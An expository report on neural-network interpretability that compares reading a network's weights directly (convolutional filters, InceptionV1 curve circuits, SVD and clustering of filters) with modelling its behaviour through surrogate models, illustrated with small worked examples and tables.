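# Direct and Indirect Interpretability: Reading a Network's Weights or Modelling Its Behaviour

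## The two routes and what each one works from

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns. An engineer picks an architecture and a training procedure, and the procedure sets millions or billions of numbers. The finished network classifies images or predicts text, but it comes with no explanation of what those numbers do.

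A researcher can interpret a network by a direct or an indirect route. On the direct route, she reads the network's weights and works out what its parts respond to. On the indirect route, she gives the network inputs, records its outputs, and fits a simpler model that behaves in nearly the same way. She then studies that model instead of the weights.

### The parts of a network

A network consists of units (also called neurons) in successive layers. Each unit multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The result is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights (also called parameters, a term that usually includes the biases). They stay the same after training, while the activations change with every input.

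El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, name the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, among the most popular activation functions. A ReLU unit's activation equals its weighted sum when that sum is positive, and 0 otherwise.

Image networks often use convolutional layers, which slide small arrays of weights, called filters or kernels, across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the results. A 3-by-3 filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right gives 0 on a patch of even brightness, because the two sides cancel. At a boundary where the pixels under the left and middle columns are 0 and those under the right column are 1, it gives 3. The filter therefore detects a vertical edge that is dark on the left and bright on the right, and one can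 work this out from its nine weights without running it on an image.

A feature is a property of the input that some part of a network detects, such as a vertical edge. Barez and colleagues report that Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of AlexNet, an image classifier, in 2014 and found that the early layers detected edges, while deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. However, features and units do not always correspond one to one. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units, so features share units and the weights of a single unit mix several detectors.

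### What each route needs and what it delivers

The direct route works from a network's weights and architecture. It needs both because a weight of −1 means little unless we know which two units it connects and which activation function follows. It produces claims about parts of the network, such as that a filter detects vertical edges or that a unit compares two inputs. A correct claim of this kind holds for every input, since the weights do not change between inputs.

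The size of large networks makes the direct route difficult. AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022), in *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, call it impractical to parse all 175 billion parameters of the language model GPT-3. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, makes the same point about single predictions, which can take millions of multiplications, far more than a person could follow. So in practice, the direct route means reading selected parts or looking for patterns that recur across many weights.

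The indirect route needs only the ability to query the network, which means submitting an input and obtaining the output. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) describes the simplest version. A researcher records the network's outputs b(x₁), …, b(xₙ) for a set of inputs x₁, …, xₙ and trains a decision tree on the pairs. The tree learns to predict the network's outputs, including its mistakes, rather than the true answers. Researchers call the result a surrogate model. A global surrogate covers the whole input distribution, and a local one covers the area around a single input.

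The indirect route produces a second model, called a surrogate, that can be interpreted in place of the original. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, note that the interpretation rests on the surrogate's components, such as the splits of a tree or the coefficients of a linear formula. For networks that choose actions, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the explanation still describes the approximation, even when the surrogate performs reasonably and matches the original reasonably well.

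Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the network it imitates, and accuracy is how closely a model's outputs match the true answers. High fidelity does not guarantee high accuracy. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate closely matched a network that predicted medical insurance costs but still underperformed on the true costs.

### A network small enough to take both ways

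Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden units (call them A and B) and one output:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

The direct route works from the weights. Unit A has weight 1 on x1 and weight −1 on x2, so after the ReLU it outputs x1 − x2 when x1 is larger and 0 otherwise. Unit B has the signs swapped, so it outputs x2 − x1 when x2 is larger and 0 otherwise. The two units are never active together, and the output adds them with weight 1 each, which leaves whichever difference is positive. So f = |x1 − x2| for every pair of real numbers, including pairs the network is never given.

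*REALM* (2026), a paper on surrogates for ReLU networks, describes how these networks divide their input space into flat-sided cells and compute an affine map (a weighted sum plus a constant) within each cell. The toy network has two cells, which meet along the diagonal x1 = x2. For ordinary networks, though, *REALM* calls direct use of the exact cells impractical, because the explanations become highly localized and hard to compare across inputs.

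Now suppose a researcher cannot see the weights. She queries the network at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and gets 0, 1, 1 and 0 respectively. She first fits a linear surrogate, g = a + b₁x1 + b₂x2, by least squares. The outputs average 0.5 whether x1 is 0 or 1, so the best slope on x1 is zero, and the same is true of x2. The surrogate therefore predicts 0.5 everywhere. Each prediction is off by 0.5, which is no better than guessing the average, so R-squared (the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces) is 0. Someone who took these coefficients at face value would conclude that neither input has any effect.

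A decision tree of depth two does better. It tests whether x1 is above 0.5, then on each branch whether x2 is above 0.5, and its four leaves hold the four recorded outputs. A tree-growing algorithm that requires an immediate gain from every split would not find this tree, because no single split on either input reduces the error. It would stop at the root and return 0.5 again. The depth-two tree is perfect on the four queries but fails quickly away from them.

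| Input (x1, x2) | Queried? | Unit A | Unit B | Network | Linear surrogate | Depth-two tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (3, 1) | no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

At (2, 0) the tree outputs 1 and the network outputs 2. The tree can only output 0 or 1, while the network's output grows without limit as the inputs move apart.

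A fifth query, at (2, 0), would have shown that the tree was wrong. A local surrogate would have done better around that point. The network gives 2 at (2, 0), 2.1 at (2.1, 0) and 1.9 at (2, 0.1), and the linear formula through those three values is x1 − x2, which is exactly right wherever x1 is larger than x2. On the other side of the diagonal it has the wrong sign, predicting −2 at (0, 2), where the network gives 2. The surrogate |x1 − x2| would match the network on every query, but without some further assumption about the network, no finite number of matches could prove that the formula holds everywhere.

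The example also makes the direct route look easier than it is. Its weights are whole numbers, it has only two hidden units, and training did not produce it. Even so, a reader can't interpret any single weight without following the path from input to output. For example, doubling both of unit A's input weights and halving its output weight changes the numbers but not the function the network computes.

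### Older names and rival meanings

"Direct" and "indirect" are not settled terms. The distinction itself is old, and researchers have drawn it in slightly different places under several names.

The closest precedent for this distinction comes from rule extraction, a field that turns trained networks into if-then rules. El Mekkaoui and colleagues date its first method to 1988. In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) proposed classifying these methods by five criteria, including translucency, which is how far a method examines the network's internals. Decompositional methods extract rules for each hidden and output unit, then combine them into rules that lead from inputs to outputs. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its behaviour. Eclectic methods examine the units but produce only rules that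 relate inputs to outputs.

Accounts differ on who coined the terms. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) says that Craven and Shavlik introduced the pedagogical approach in 1994 and that Andrews and his co-authors named it, whereas *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) credits Craven and Shavlik with the label "decompositional". Their best-known algorithm, TREPAN, is pedagogical. It uses queries to grow a decision tree that approximates the network. Craven and Shavlik presented it in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), where they already distinguished the tree's fidelity from its accuracy.

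The older distinction between decompositional and pedagogical methods closely matches the one between direct and indirect interpretability in the access each method needs. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) observes that decompositional methods require full access to the network, while pedagogical ones work from the input and output space. The two distinctions match less closely in what the methods produce. A decompositional method also produces a set of rules that stands in for the network, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues add that such methods assume discrete activation values. Applied to the toy network with inputs of 0 and 1, a decompositional method could give the rule "if x1 and not x2, then unit A is on". That rule comes from inside the network, but like the tree, it loses the difference between (1, 0) and (2, 0).

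A more recent pair of terms is model-specific and model-agnostic. Molnar and colleagues hold that the analysis of components is always model-specific, because it depends on the model's structure, and that a surrogate fitted to inputs and outputs is model-agnostic. But both categories are wider than the two routes. *Methods Overview* classifies the search for images that a neuron responds to most as model-specific, although it involves no reading of weights. It classifies permutation feature importance as model-agnostic. This method shuffles the values of one input feature and measures how much the model's error grows, which requires queries but no surrogate. The two routes therefore leave out a good deal of interpretability research.

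*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton) separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which concerns what else can be learned from it. One form of transparency is decomposability, where every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. This is roughly the goal of the direct route, which proceeds piece by piece, although Lipton classes visualisations of learned representations as post hoc explanation. Lipton also warns against assuming that linear models and trees are inherently readable, and the warning applies when they are used as surrogates for a network. A deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact network. Even a single coefficient can mislead, as the one linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators for old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

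Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah and a series of articles that began in 2020. The first article set out to understand neurons "in terms of their weights", which is almost exactly how this report describes the direct route. The phrase has since spread, and Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings in use, from a strict one that requires causal claims about a network's intermediate representations to a loose one that covers the whole field.

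*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the dichotomy many researchers draw between mechanistic and behavioural approaches "at best, misleading", because studies of behaviour show which phenomena need a mechanism to explain them. I think the toy network is a small example of this.

Someone who sees the outputs 0, 1, 1, 0 before reading the weights has reason to look for a part that compares the two inputs.

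Some authors use "direct" and "indirect" in other senses. AlRegib and Prabhushankar call an explanation indirect if it is a visualisation that requires further deduction about the network, such as a picture of what activates a given layer, and direct if it is a map that highlights the image regions behind a prediction. Much work on the inside of a network counts as indirect by that definition. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) uses "direct" in a sense closer to reading the network itself. It calls a method direct if it explains a trained network without extracting an interpretable model from it, which excludes surrogates but includes heatmaps of important pixels and many studies of activations.

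*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "surrogate" in a wider sense that covers every explanation. A surrogate in this sense is a simpler computational description that should answer chosen causal questions about the system. The formula |x1 − x2| would then be a surrogate even when someone derives it from the weights. Only the narrower sense, a model trained to reproduce another model's outputs, separates the two routes.

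### Where activations fit

Studies of activations fall between the two routes. The researcher needs access to the network's internals to record what its units do as it runs, but does not have to read the weights. In a typical study, researchers train a small model, called a probing classifier, on the activations of one layer to test whether a property such as sentence length can be recovered from them.

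In the table above, the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) are identical, but the activations show that a different unit responds to each. But the four queried rows fit two descriptions of unit A equally well. It might compute x1 − x2 whenever that is positive, or it might output 1 whenever x1 is larger than x2. Telling these apart requires another input, such as (2, 0), or a look at the weights. Activations come from inside the network, but like outputs, they are evidence from a sample of inputs.

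Recovering a property from activations also does not show that the network uses it. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many early probing methods, without proper experimental design, appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained representations. Other methods apply the tools of the indirect route inside the network by fitting a surrogate to the activations of a single layer.

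## Reading convolutional filters and the connections between them

Reading weights directly is easiest in the first layer of an image network, because the inputs to that layer are pixels. A researcher can display a filter's weights as a small picture and see what the filter detects. Pictures of the weights in deeper layers reveal very little, and most of the methods described here are meant to make those weights interpretable.

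### First-layer filters as pictures

The vertical-edge filter from before, whose columns hold −1, 0 and 1, fits in four positions along a strip of three identical rows, each with pixel values 2, 2, 2, 7, 7, 7. In the first and last positions, it covers pixels of equal brightness and gives 0. In the middle two, its left column covers 2s and its right column covers 7s, so it gives 3 × (7 − 2) = 15. The outputs 0, 15, 15, 0 mark where the brightness changes.

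The table applies the same filter to single patches, followed by a ReLU with no bias.

| Patch, row by row | What it contains | Filter output | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 2 7 / 2 2 7 / 2 2 7 | vertical edge, bright on the right | 15 | 15 |
| 52 52 57 / 52 52 57 / 52 52 57 | the same edge in a brighter image | 15 | 15 |
| 2 2 7 / 2 7 7 / 7 7 7 | diagonal edge | 10 | 10 |
| 2 2 2 / 2 2 2 / 7 7 7 | horizontal edge | 0 | 0 |
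| 7 7 2 / 7 7 2 / 7 7 2 | vertical edge, bright on the left | −15 | 0 |

If we print −1 as black, 0 as grey and 1 as white, the picture shows a dark stripe on the left and a light one on the right, which is the pattern the filter responds to. The sum of products that a filter computes is called a dot product. Among all patches with the same amount of contrast, the dot product is largest for the patch whose contrasts are proportional to the weights, so a picture of a filter also shows the patch that excites it most.

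Colour images have three input channels, so each first-layer unit has three grids of weights, one each for red, green and blue, which together make one colour picture. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) gives AlexNet as the standard example. Its first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, large enough for patterns to be visible, and the original AlexNet article printed all of them. A filter with positive red weights on one side and positive green weights on the other is easy to recognise as a colour-contrast detector. Many of the others are Gabor filters, striped patches that fade towards their borders and respond to edges at one angle. According to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), it is widely accepted that networks trained on natural images learn Gabor filters in their first layer. The method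 also works on other raw inputs, such as DNA, where a first-layer filter can correspond to a short sequence pattern called a motif.

### Why the picture fails in deeper layers

From the second layer on, the inputs are the activations of earlier units. A unit that receives 200 channels through 5-by-5 filters has 200 grids of weights, or 5,000 weights in total. These can't be shown as a single colour image, which has only three channels.

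What a single grid detects also depends on its input channel. Suppose a deep unit has the −1, 0, 1 grid on one of its input channels. If that channel detects fur, the grid responds to fur on the right with none on the left, and if the channel detects horizontal lines, the same grid responds to lines in that arrangement. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues add that the activation functions between layers can make pictures of such grids misleading, and that this is why AlexNet's creators displayed only the first layer.

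In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) describe three obstacles to reading weights. Hidden-layer weights have no context, the interactions that matter often run through several layers, and there are too many weights to inspect. As a quick partial fix, they suggest compressing a unit's input channels into three components and displaying those as red, green and blue. The compression is a form of non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates many channels as mixtures of a few. The picture shows whether the weights have any spatial structure, which is a useful check on training, but it doesn't identify the features involved. In the last convolutional layers of some networks, such pictures show horizontal bands in every unit. *Weight Banding* (2021) reports that the pattern looked so uniform that its discoverers first thought it was a bug.

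### Labelling the units on both ends of a connection

Most of the work on hidden-layer filters comes from the Circuits project, a series of articles that Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI began in 2020. They mainly studied InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) divides the work into two steps, first understanding the units and then understanding the weights that connect them.

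For the first step, the project relied heavily on feature visualization. A program starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise one unit's activation. The final image shows what activates the unit most. The researchers compare it with dataset photographs that strongly activate the unit, then give the unit a label such as "wheel" or "left-facing dog head".

In the second step, they choose one output unit and find the input channels with the largest weights to it. Each channel contributes one grid of weights, which they display between the pictures of the two units it connects. A positive weight means that the input feature, at that position, raises the output unit's activation, and a negative weight means that it lowers it. Olah and colleagues read a car detector this way and found positive weights for windows in the upper part of the grid and for wheels in the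 lower part. Another unit, which detects a dog's head together with its neck, has positive weights for the head only on the side where the head belongs.

Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues object that feature visualizations can be hard to interpret, so labelling only moves the problem from the weights to the features. The objection has some force. Olah shows how a label can go wrong with the example of a unit that fires for dog heads. The photographs alone would also fit a detector for snouts or for a kind of fur found on heads. The feature visualization favours the dog-head label because it contains a snout, eyes and fur in a head-like arrangement, but this evidence comes from running the network. Past the first layer, then, the direct route relies on experiments with inputs to identify the parts, and uses the weights only to explain how they combine.

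Labelling units also means assuming that each one detects a single thing. Some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five, the single grid of weights between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

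### Expanded weights and what they leave out

Labelling works on a single connection, but the two units of interest are often not in adjacent layers. InceptionV1, for example, often saves computation by using a 1-by-1 convolution, called a bottleneck, to compress many channels into a few before applying its larger filters. These few channels carry so much information that they are often polysemantic, so researchers prefer to skip them and connect the wider layers on either side.

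They do this by multiplying the weights along each path and adding up the products. Suppose input i connects to middle unit j with weight A(j, i), and unit j connects to the output with weight B(j). The expanded weight from i to the output is the sum of B(j) × A(j, i) over the middle units. Voss and colleagues compute it as a gradient (the rate at which the output changes as an input changes), after replacing every nonlinear step with the closest linear one.

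Expanded weights sometimes show structure that isn't visible in single connections. One InceptionV1 unit responds to black-and-white centres, and its strongest inputs are several units that separate black and white from colour. Expanding the weights one layer further back shows that together these inputs respond to an absence of colour in the middle of the patch.

The drawback is that expanded weights include paths that a ReLU blocks. The two-unit network for |x1 − x2| shows this. Input x1 reaches the output through unit A with weight 1 × 1 and through unit B with weight 1 × (−1). Adding the two paths gives an expanded weight of 0, and the same holds for x2. The expanded weights therefore wrongly suggest that neither input matters, as the linear surrogate did. At (2, 0) unit B is off, so only the path through A is open and the true effect of x1 is 1. At (0, 2) only the path through B is open,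 and the effect is −1.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of units in InceptionV1 that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. A later boundary detector takes input from units that detect this change in either direction. Voss and colleagues find that a unit two layers before the boundary detector strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors. When they expand the weights, however, the unit appears to have almost no influence on the boundary detector, because its excitatory and inhibitory effects cancel.

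They suggest several ways around this, such as taking the gradient for one particular image, or searching for the largest gradient that any input can produce between two units. In the toy network, the first method gives 1 for x1 at (2, 0), which is correct there. But these methods need inputs and lose some of the generality that makes reading the weights attractive.

### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

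The most thorough of these readings concerns ten units in a layer called mixed3b. Each unit responds to curves in a particular orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels, and together the units cover most orientations.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) first tested whether "curve detector" was the right label by showing the units artificial curves of varying angle and radius. Each unit responded most around its preferred angle, and some drawings pushed a unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average activation. The researchers also rotated photographs, and one unit stopped responding as the next became active. For one of the ten units, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The strong activations came mostly from curves. Weak activations are far more common and harder to classify. When activations were weighted by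 their size, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's expected output. *Curve Detectors* attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and a closer look revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

The weights then showed how the network builds these detectors. Edge filters feed detectors for short line fragments, which feed detectors for longer lines and early curves, and these feed the ten units. Olah and colleagues examine the last step, where a 5-by-5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a full one. When the two have the same orientation, the positive weights form the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The grid below illustrates this layout with invented numbers for an arch-shaped curve.

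```
 0   2   3   2   0
 2   0  -1   0   2
 2  -1   0  -1   2
 0   0   0   0   0
 0   0   0   0   0
```

This grid contributes 15 to the full detector if the early arch detector has activation 1 at the seven positions with positive weights and 0 elsewhere, but contributes 0 if the early detector is active only at the centre. So the full detector responds to a chain of short curves that follow one longer curve. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, so a cup-shaped curve would inhibit the full detector.

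These negative weights may explain why, in *Curve Detectors*, the early curve detectors also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, while the ten in mixed3b do not.

A detector rotated by 45 degrees also has roughly the same grids rotated by 45 degrees, which the project calls equivariance. This saves a great deal of work, because someone who has read one detector's connections has largely read those of the whole family.

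This reading is incomplete. The 5-by-5 filters sit behind a bottleneck, so the displayed grids show expanded weights, which leave out one ReLU. The researchers also mostly set aside a long tail of small weights. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what many of these weights do, and Voss and colleagues think they could hold an important part of the explanation.

### Writing the weights by hand

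An account of a few hundred large weights could be wrong or leave out something essential. To check theirs, the researchers wrote a second set of weights themselves. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports the result. Olah built the first version and Cammarata extended it. Olah's slides describe a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, ending in curve detectors. The program used no training and no numbers copied from InceptionV1. A short program can produce the circuit's around 50,000 weights because most of them are rotated copies of a few patterns.

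*Curve Circuits* then compares both networks on the same artificial curves and reports that the handmade units approximate the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations.

This is strong evidence that the algorithm they described is enough to detect curves. A surrogate matches a network because it is trained to, whereas nobody fitted these weights to InceptionV1's outputs. If the description had contained a serious mistake, the units built from it would probably have failed to detect curves.

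The test is weaker as evidence about everything else in the trained weights. The comparison used drawn curves, and the handmade units did not handle colours and textures the way the trained ones do. Some of the small weights left out of the reading may well help with colours and textures. *Image Model Interpretability*, a community list of research problems, still includes the questions of how well curve detectors can be hand-coded and whether the code can handle colour.

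Rewriting a circuit tests whether an account of it is sufficient, but a network can contain a working mechanism and make little use of it. The project therefore also edited circuits to test whether the network depends on particular parts. Olah reports that removing InceptionV1's detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

### Decomposing a whole layer

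Choosing units by hand and then choosing their largest weights leaves a lot to the researcher's judgement. In *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) instead look for the most important patterns in a layer using the singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple patterns ranked by strength.

The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional array, with d filters, c input channels and k-by-k positions. Praggastis and colleagues first flatten each filter into one long row, which gives a matrix W with d rows and c × k × k columns. Multiplying W by a flattened patch of the input gives the outputs of all d filters at that position. The SVD then factors the matrix:

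W = U S Vᵀ

The columns of V, called right singular vectors, are patterns in the input patch, each at right angles to the others. The columns of U are the matching combinations of output channels. S holds the singular values, from largest to smallest, and each one sets how strongly the layer amplifies its pattern. For a patch p, the layer computes

W p = s₁⟨p, v₁⟩u₁ + s₂⟨p, v₂⟩u₂ + …

where ⟨p, v₁⟩ is the dot product of the patch with the first pattern. If a patch closely resembles v₁ and s₁ is large, the layer passes on a strong signal in the direction u₁.

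For example, a layer might have only two filters, the vertical-edge filter and its negative, which responds to edges that are bright on the left. The matrix then has two rows and nine columns. Its first singular vector is the edge pattern divided by its length, √6, and the corresponding singular value is √12, or about 3.46. The second singular value is 0 because both rows are multiples of the same pattern.

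Praggastis and colleagues treat the singular vectors with the largest singular values as the network's most important features. They rely on a result by Dittmer, King and Maass that only inputs closely aligned with these vectors pass strongly through a ReLU. To find out what a vector represents, they run images through the network, record the average signal along each vector, and note the classes for which the signal is usually high. A vector with a high signal for many classes should correspond to a general feature, and one with a high signal for a single class to a more specific feature. They tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Its first layer's 32 filters reduce to nine patterns because a 3-by-3 patch in one channel has only nine pixels.

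Their validation mostly concerns the narrower question of how to turn the four-dimensional array into a matrix. An alternative is to write out the filter's action on the entire image, with a separate row for every position. For the second layer of VGG-16, another image classifier, this gives about 3.2 million singular values, compared with 64 for the compact matrix. To choose between the two matrices, they used Martin and Mahoney's work on fully connected layers. In well-trained networks, the squared singular values tend to have a heavy tail, with a few values much larger than the rest. Martin and Mahoney fit a power law to each layer's tail and combine the exponents, weighted by the logarithm of each layer's largest squared value, into a score that predicts test accuracy without any test data.

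Praggastis and colleagues computed this score with both matrices for three families of networks on which the earlier work had given mixed results. The score predicted test accuracy considerably better when computed from the compact matrix. In VGG-16's first layer, only the compact matrix showed the heavy tail.

So the compact matrix seems to capture something that training puts into the weights, but the test does not show that any individual singular vector matches a feature a person would recognise, or that the network uses it as a unit. In the two-filter layer, for example, the SVD finds one pattern, but after the ReLU the network has two detectors, one for each direction of the edge. Voss and colleagues similarly warn that factoring weights in general produces factors that no longer line up with the activation functions. Praggastis and colleagues cite evidence from Bau and others that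 individual channels are more meaningful than random rotations of them. They answer that singular vectors are far from random, which is true, but this does not show they are more meaningful than the channels.

### Labour, coverage and later work

Olah and colleagues mention thousands of hours spent studying individual units. The curve family alone, ten of the network's roughly 10,000 units, took months instead of the expected week. *Curve Detectors* argues that this overstates the time usually needed, because the researchers understood the basics of the family at first glance and spent the months on checking and detail. That may be right about labelling units, but it is less reassuring about reading weights, since the hand-written circuit came out of the slow part of the work.

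By mid-2020, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 units "quite well", with roughly 80% coverage in the early layers. These are the team's own estimates, and they count units with a convincing label. Researchers had read and tested a much smaller share of the weights in the way they had for the curve circuit. Olah's slides also state that no one fully understood any non-trivial network.

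Olah and colleagues also saw curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but they call this evidence anecdotal. A conference abstract from another group, *Shape processing algorithms in V4 derived from neural network models*, traces connections in AlexNet from third-layer units back through the second layer to the Gabor-like filters of the first. It uses the result to form hypotheses about V4, an area of the visual cortex that processes shape.

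Gorton (2024) later returned to InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations through a larger set of features, only a few of them active at a time. For mixed3b, the set was eight times as large as the layer. Gorton found curve detectors that individual units had not revealed, and split some polysemantic units into features that were easier to interpret. *Curve Detectors* had already reported gaps in the angles that its ten units cover, and attributed them partly to units that respond to two orientations. The ten units were therefore an incomplete list of the layer's curve features, though the reading of their weights has held up. Grouping similar filters automatically is another way to rely less on hand-picked units.

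Some neuroscientists now shrink a network before trying to read it. ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain's Visual Neurons Actually Work* reports that a team at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton started with a 60-million-parameter network that predicts how neurons in the macaque visual cortex respond, then compressed it into models small enough to follow like a circuit diagram. How well full-sized vision networks can be read is still largely an open question. The community list that includes a question about colour in handmade curve detectors also includes one about how well the Circuits methods would work on ResNet, ConvNeXt and vision transformers, which are all newer than InceptionV1.

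## Clustering weights to find recurring features and modules

The curve-detector work took months because people examined units and connections one at a time. If a network's weights repeat a small number of patterns, a clustering algorithm can group the repeats, and a person then needs to interpret only one example of each pattern. Some researchers group filters with similar shapes, much as others group the motifs that DNA networks detect. Another approach is to group units that are strongly connected to one another, in the hope that each group is a module with its own function.

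### Why depthwise filters are easier to compare

In an ordinary convolutional layer, every pair of input and output channels has its own grid of weights. A layer with 96 channels on each side therefore has 9,216 grids. Depthwise-separable networks split the layer into two steps. A depthwise convolution applies one spatial filter to each channel, and a pointwise convolution then mixes the channels at each position. If X_j is input channel j, K_j is its filter and W_ij is the weight from channel j to output i, the layer computes

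Y_i = W_i1 (K_1 ∗ X_1) + W_i2 (K_2 ∗ X_2) + …

where ∗ means sliding the filter across the channel. With 7-by-7 filters and 96 channels, this takes 13,920 weights instead of 451,584.

Engineers adopted the split to save computation, but it also makes the weights easier to read. The effective grid from channel j to output i is W_ij times K_j, so all the connections leaving a channel have the same shape and differ only in strength and sign.

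Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, compared random samples of grids from both kinds of network. They saw no structure in the ordinary convolutions of VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, but the same few patterns recurred in the depthwise filters of MobileNetV3, EfficientNet and ConvNeXtV2, even in the deepest layers. This contrast is less well tested than the patterns, because they judged the ordinary convolutions by eye and clustered only the depthwise filters. The contrast also concerns only random samples, and the curve circuits show that grids in an ordinary network can have a clear structure when someone picks a strong connection between two labelled units.

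### Sorting over a million filters by shape

Babaiee and colleagues collected more than a million filters of 5 by 5 weights and more than a million of 7 by 7 from publicly available networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They left out each network's first layer, which is an ordinary convolution and learns the familiar Gabor-like filters.

They first subtracted each filter's mean, then divided the result by its length, which removes differences in overall level and scale. For example, a 3-by-3 filter with 9 in the centre and 0 elsewhere has a mean of 1, so subtracting the mean gives 8 in the centre and −1 around it. Dividing by the length, √72, then gives about 0.94 and −0.12. A filter with 20 in the centre and 2 elsewhere gives the same numbers. A filter with −9 in the centre and 0 elsewhere gives those numbers with opposite signs, so it remains distinct.

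Next, they trained an autoencoder for each filter size. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from it. They used a single number between 0 and 1 as the code, which arranges all the shapes along a line that a person can inspect, though a longer code would have reconstructed the filters more accurately. They decoded 500 evenly spaced codes, looked at the resulting pictures and labelled the intervals by hand.

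For the 7-by-7 filters, they marked ten intervals. Most of the shapes resemble a difference of Gaussians (a narrow bell-shaped bump minus a wider one) or its derivatives. The difference itself has a positive centre and a negative surround, or the reverse, and responds to spots. Its first derivative is positive on one side and negative on the other, so it responds to edges. Its second derivative has a central stripe between two stripes of the opposite sign and responds to lines. Other shapes are crosses, for which the researchers have only an approximate formula.

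To classify a filter, they decoded 10,000 codes and found the reconstruction most similar to it. They measured cosine dissimilarity, which is 0 for identical shapes and 1 for unrelated ones. A 7-by-7 filter counted as classified if the dissimilarity was below 0.3, and a 5-by-5 filter if it was below 0.2.

The 0.3 threshold is fairly generous. It corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.7, and for centred filters the square of the similarity, 0.49, is the share of the variation in the weights that the matched shape explains. A filter can therefore pass with about half of its variation unexplained. But few filters would pass by chance, because two unrelated random filters of this size usually have a similarity between −0.3 and 0.3.

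| Network | Filter size | Filters classified |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-Tiny | 7 by 7 | 97.33% |
| ConvNeXtV2-Huge | 7 by 7 | 82.08% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 7 by 7 | 95.21% |
| HorNet-Tiny | 7 by 7 | 80.71% |
| HorNet-Large | 7 by 7 | 68.58% |
| MogaNet-Tiny | 7 by 7 | 80.82% |
| MogaNet-XLarge | 7 by 7 | 55.30% |
| ConvMixer | 7 by 7 | 56.64% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 5 by 5 | 87.09% |
| EfficientNet-ES, pruned | 5 by 5 | 49.78% |

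Babaiee and colleagues conclude that more accurate models generally have a larger share of filters that fit the clusters, but their own figures make me doubt this. ConvNeXtV2-Huge is more accurate than ConvNeXtV2-Tiny (86.3% against 83.0%), yet a smaller share of its filters fit, and in the HorNet and MogaNet families the share also falls from the smallest model to the largest. Training on a larger version of ImageNet had mixed effects, raising the share to 92.41% for ConvNeXtV2-Huge but lowering it to 88.09% for ConvNeXt-Tiny.

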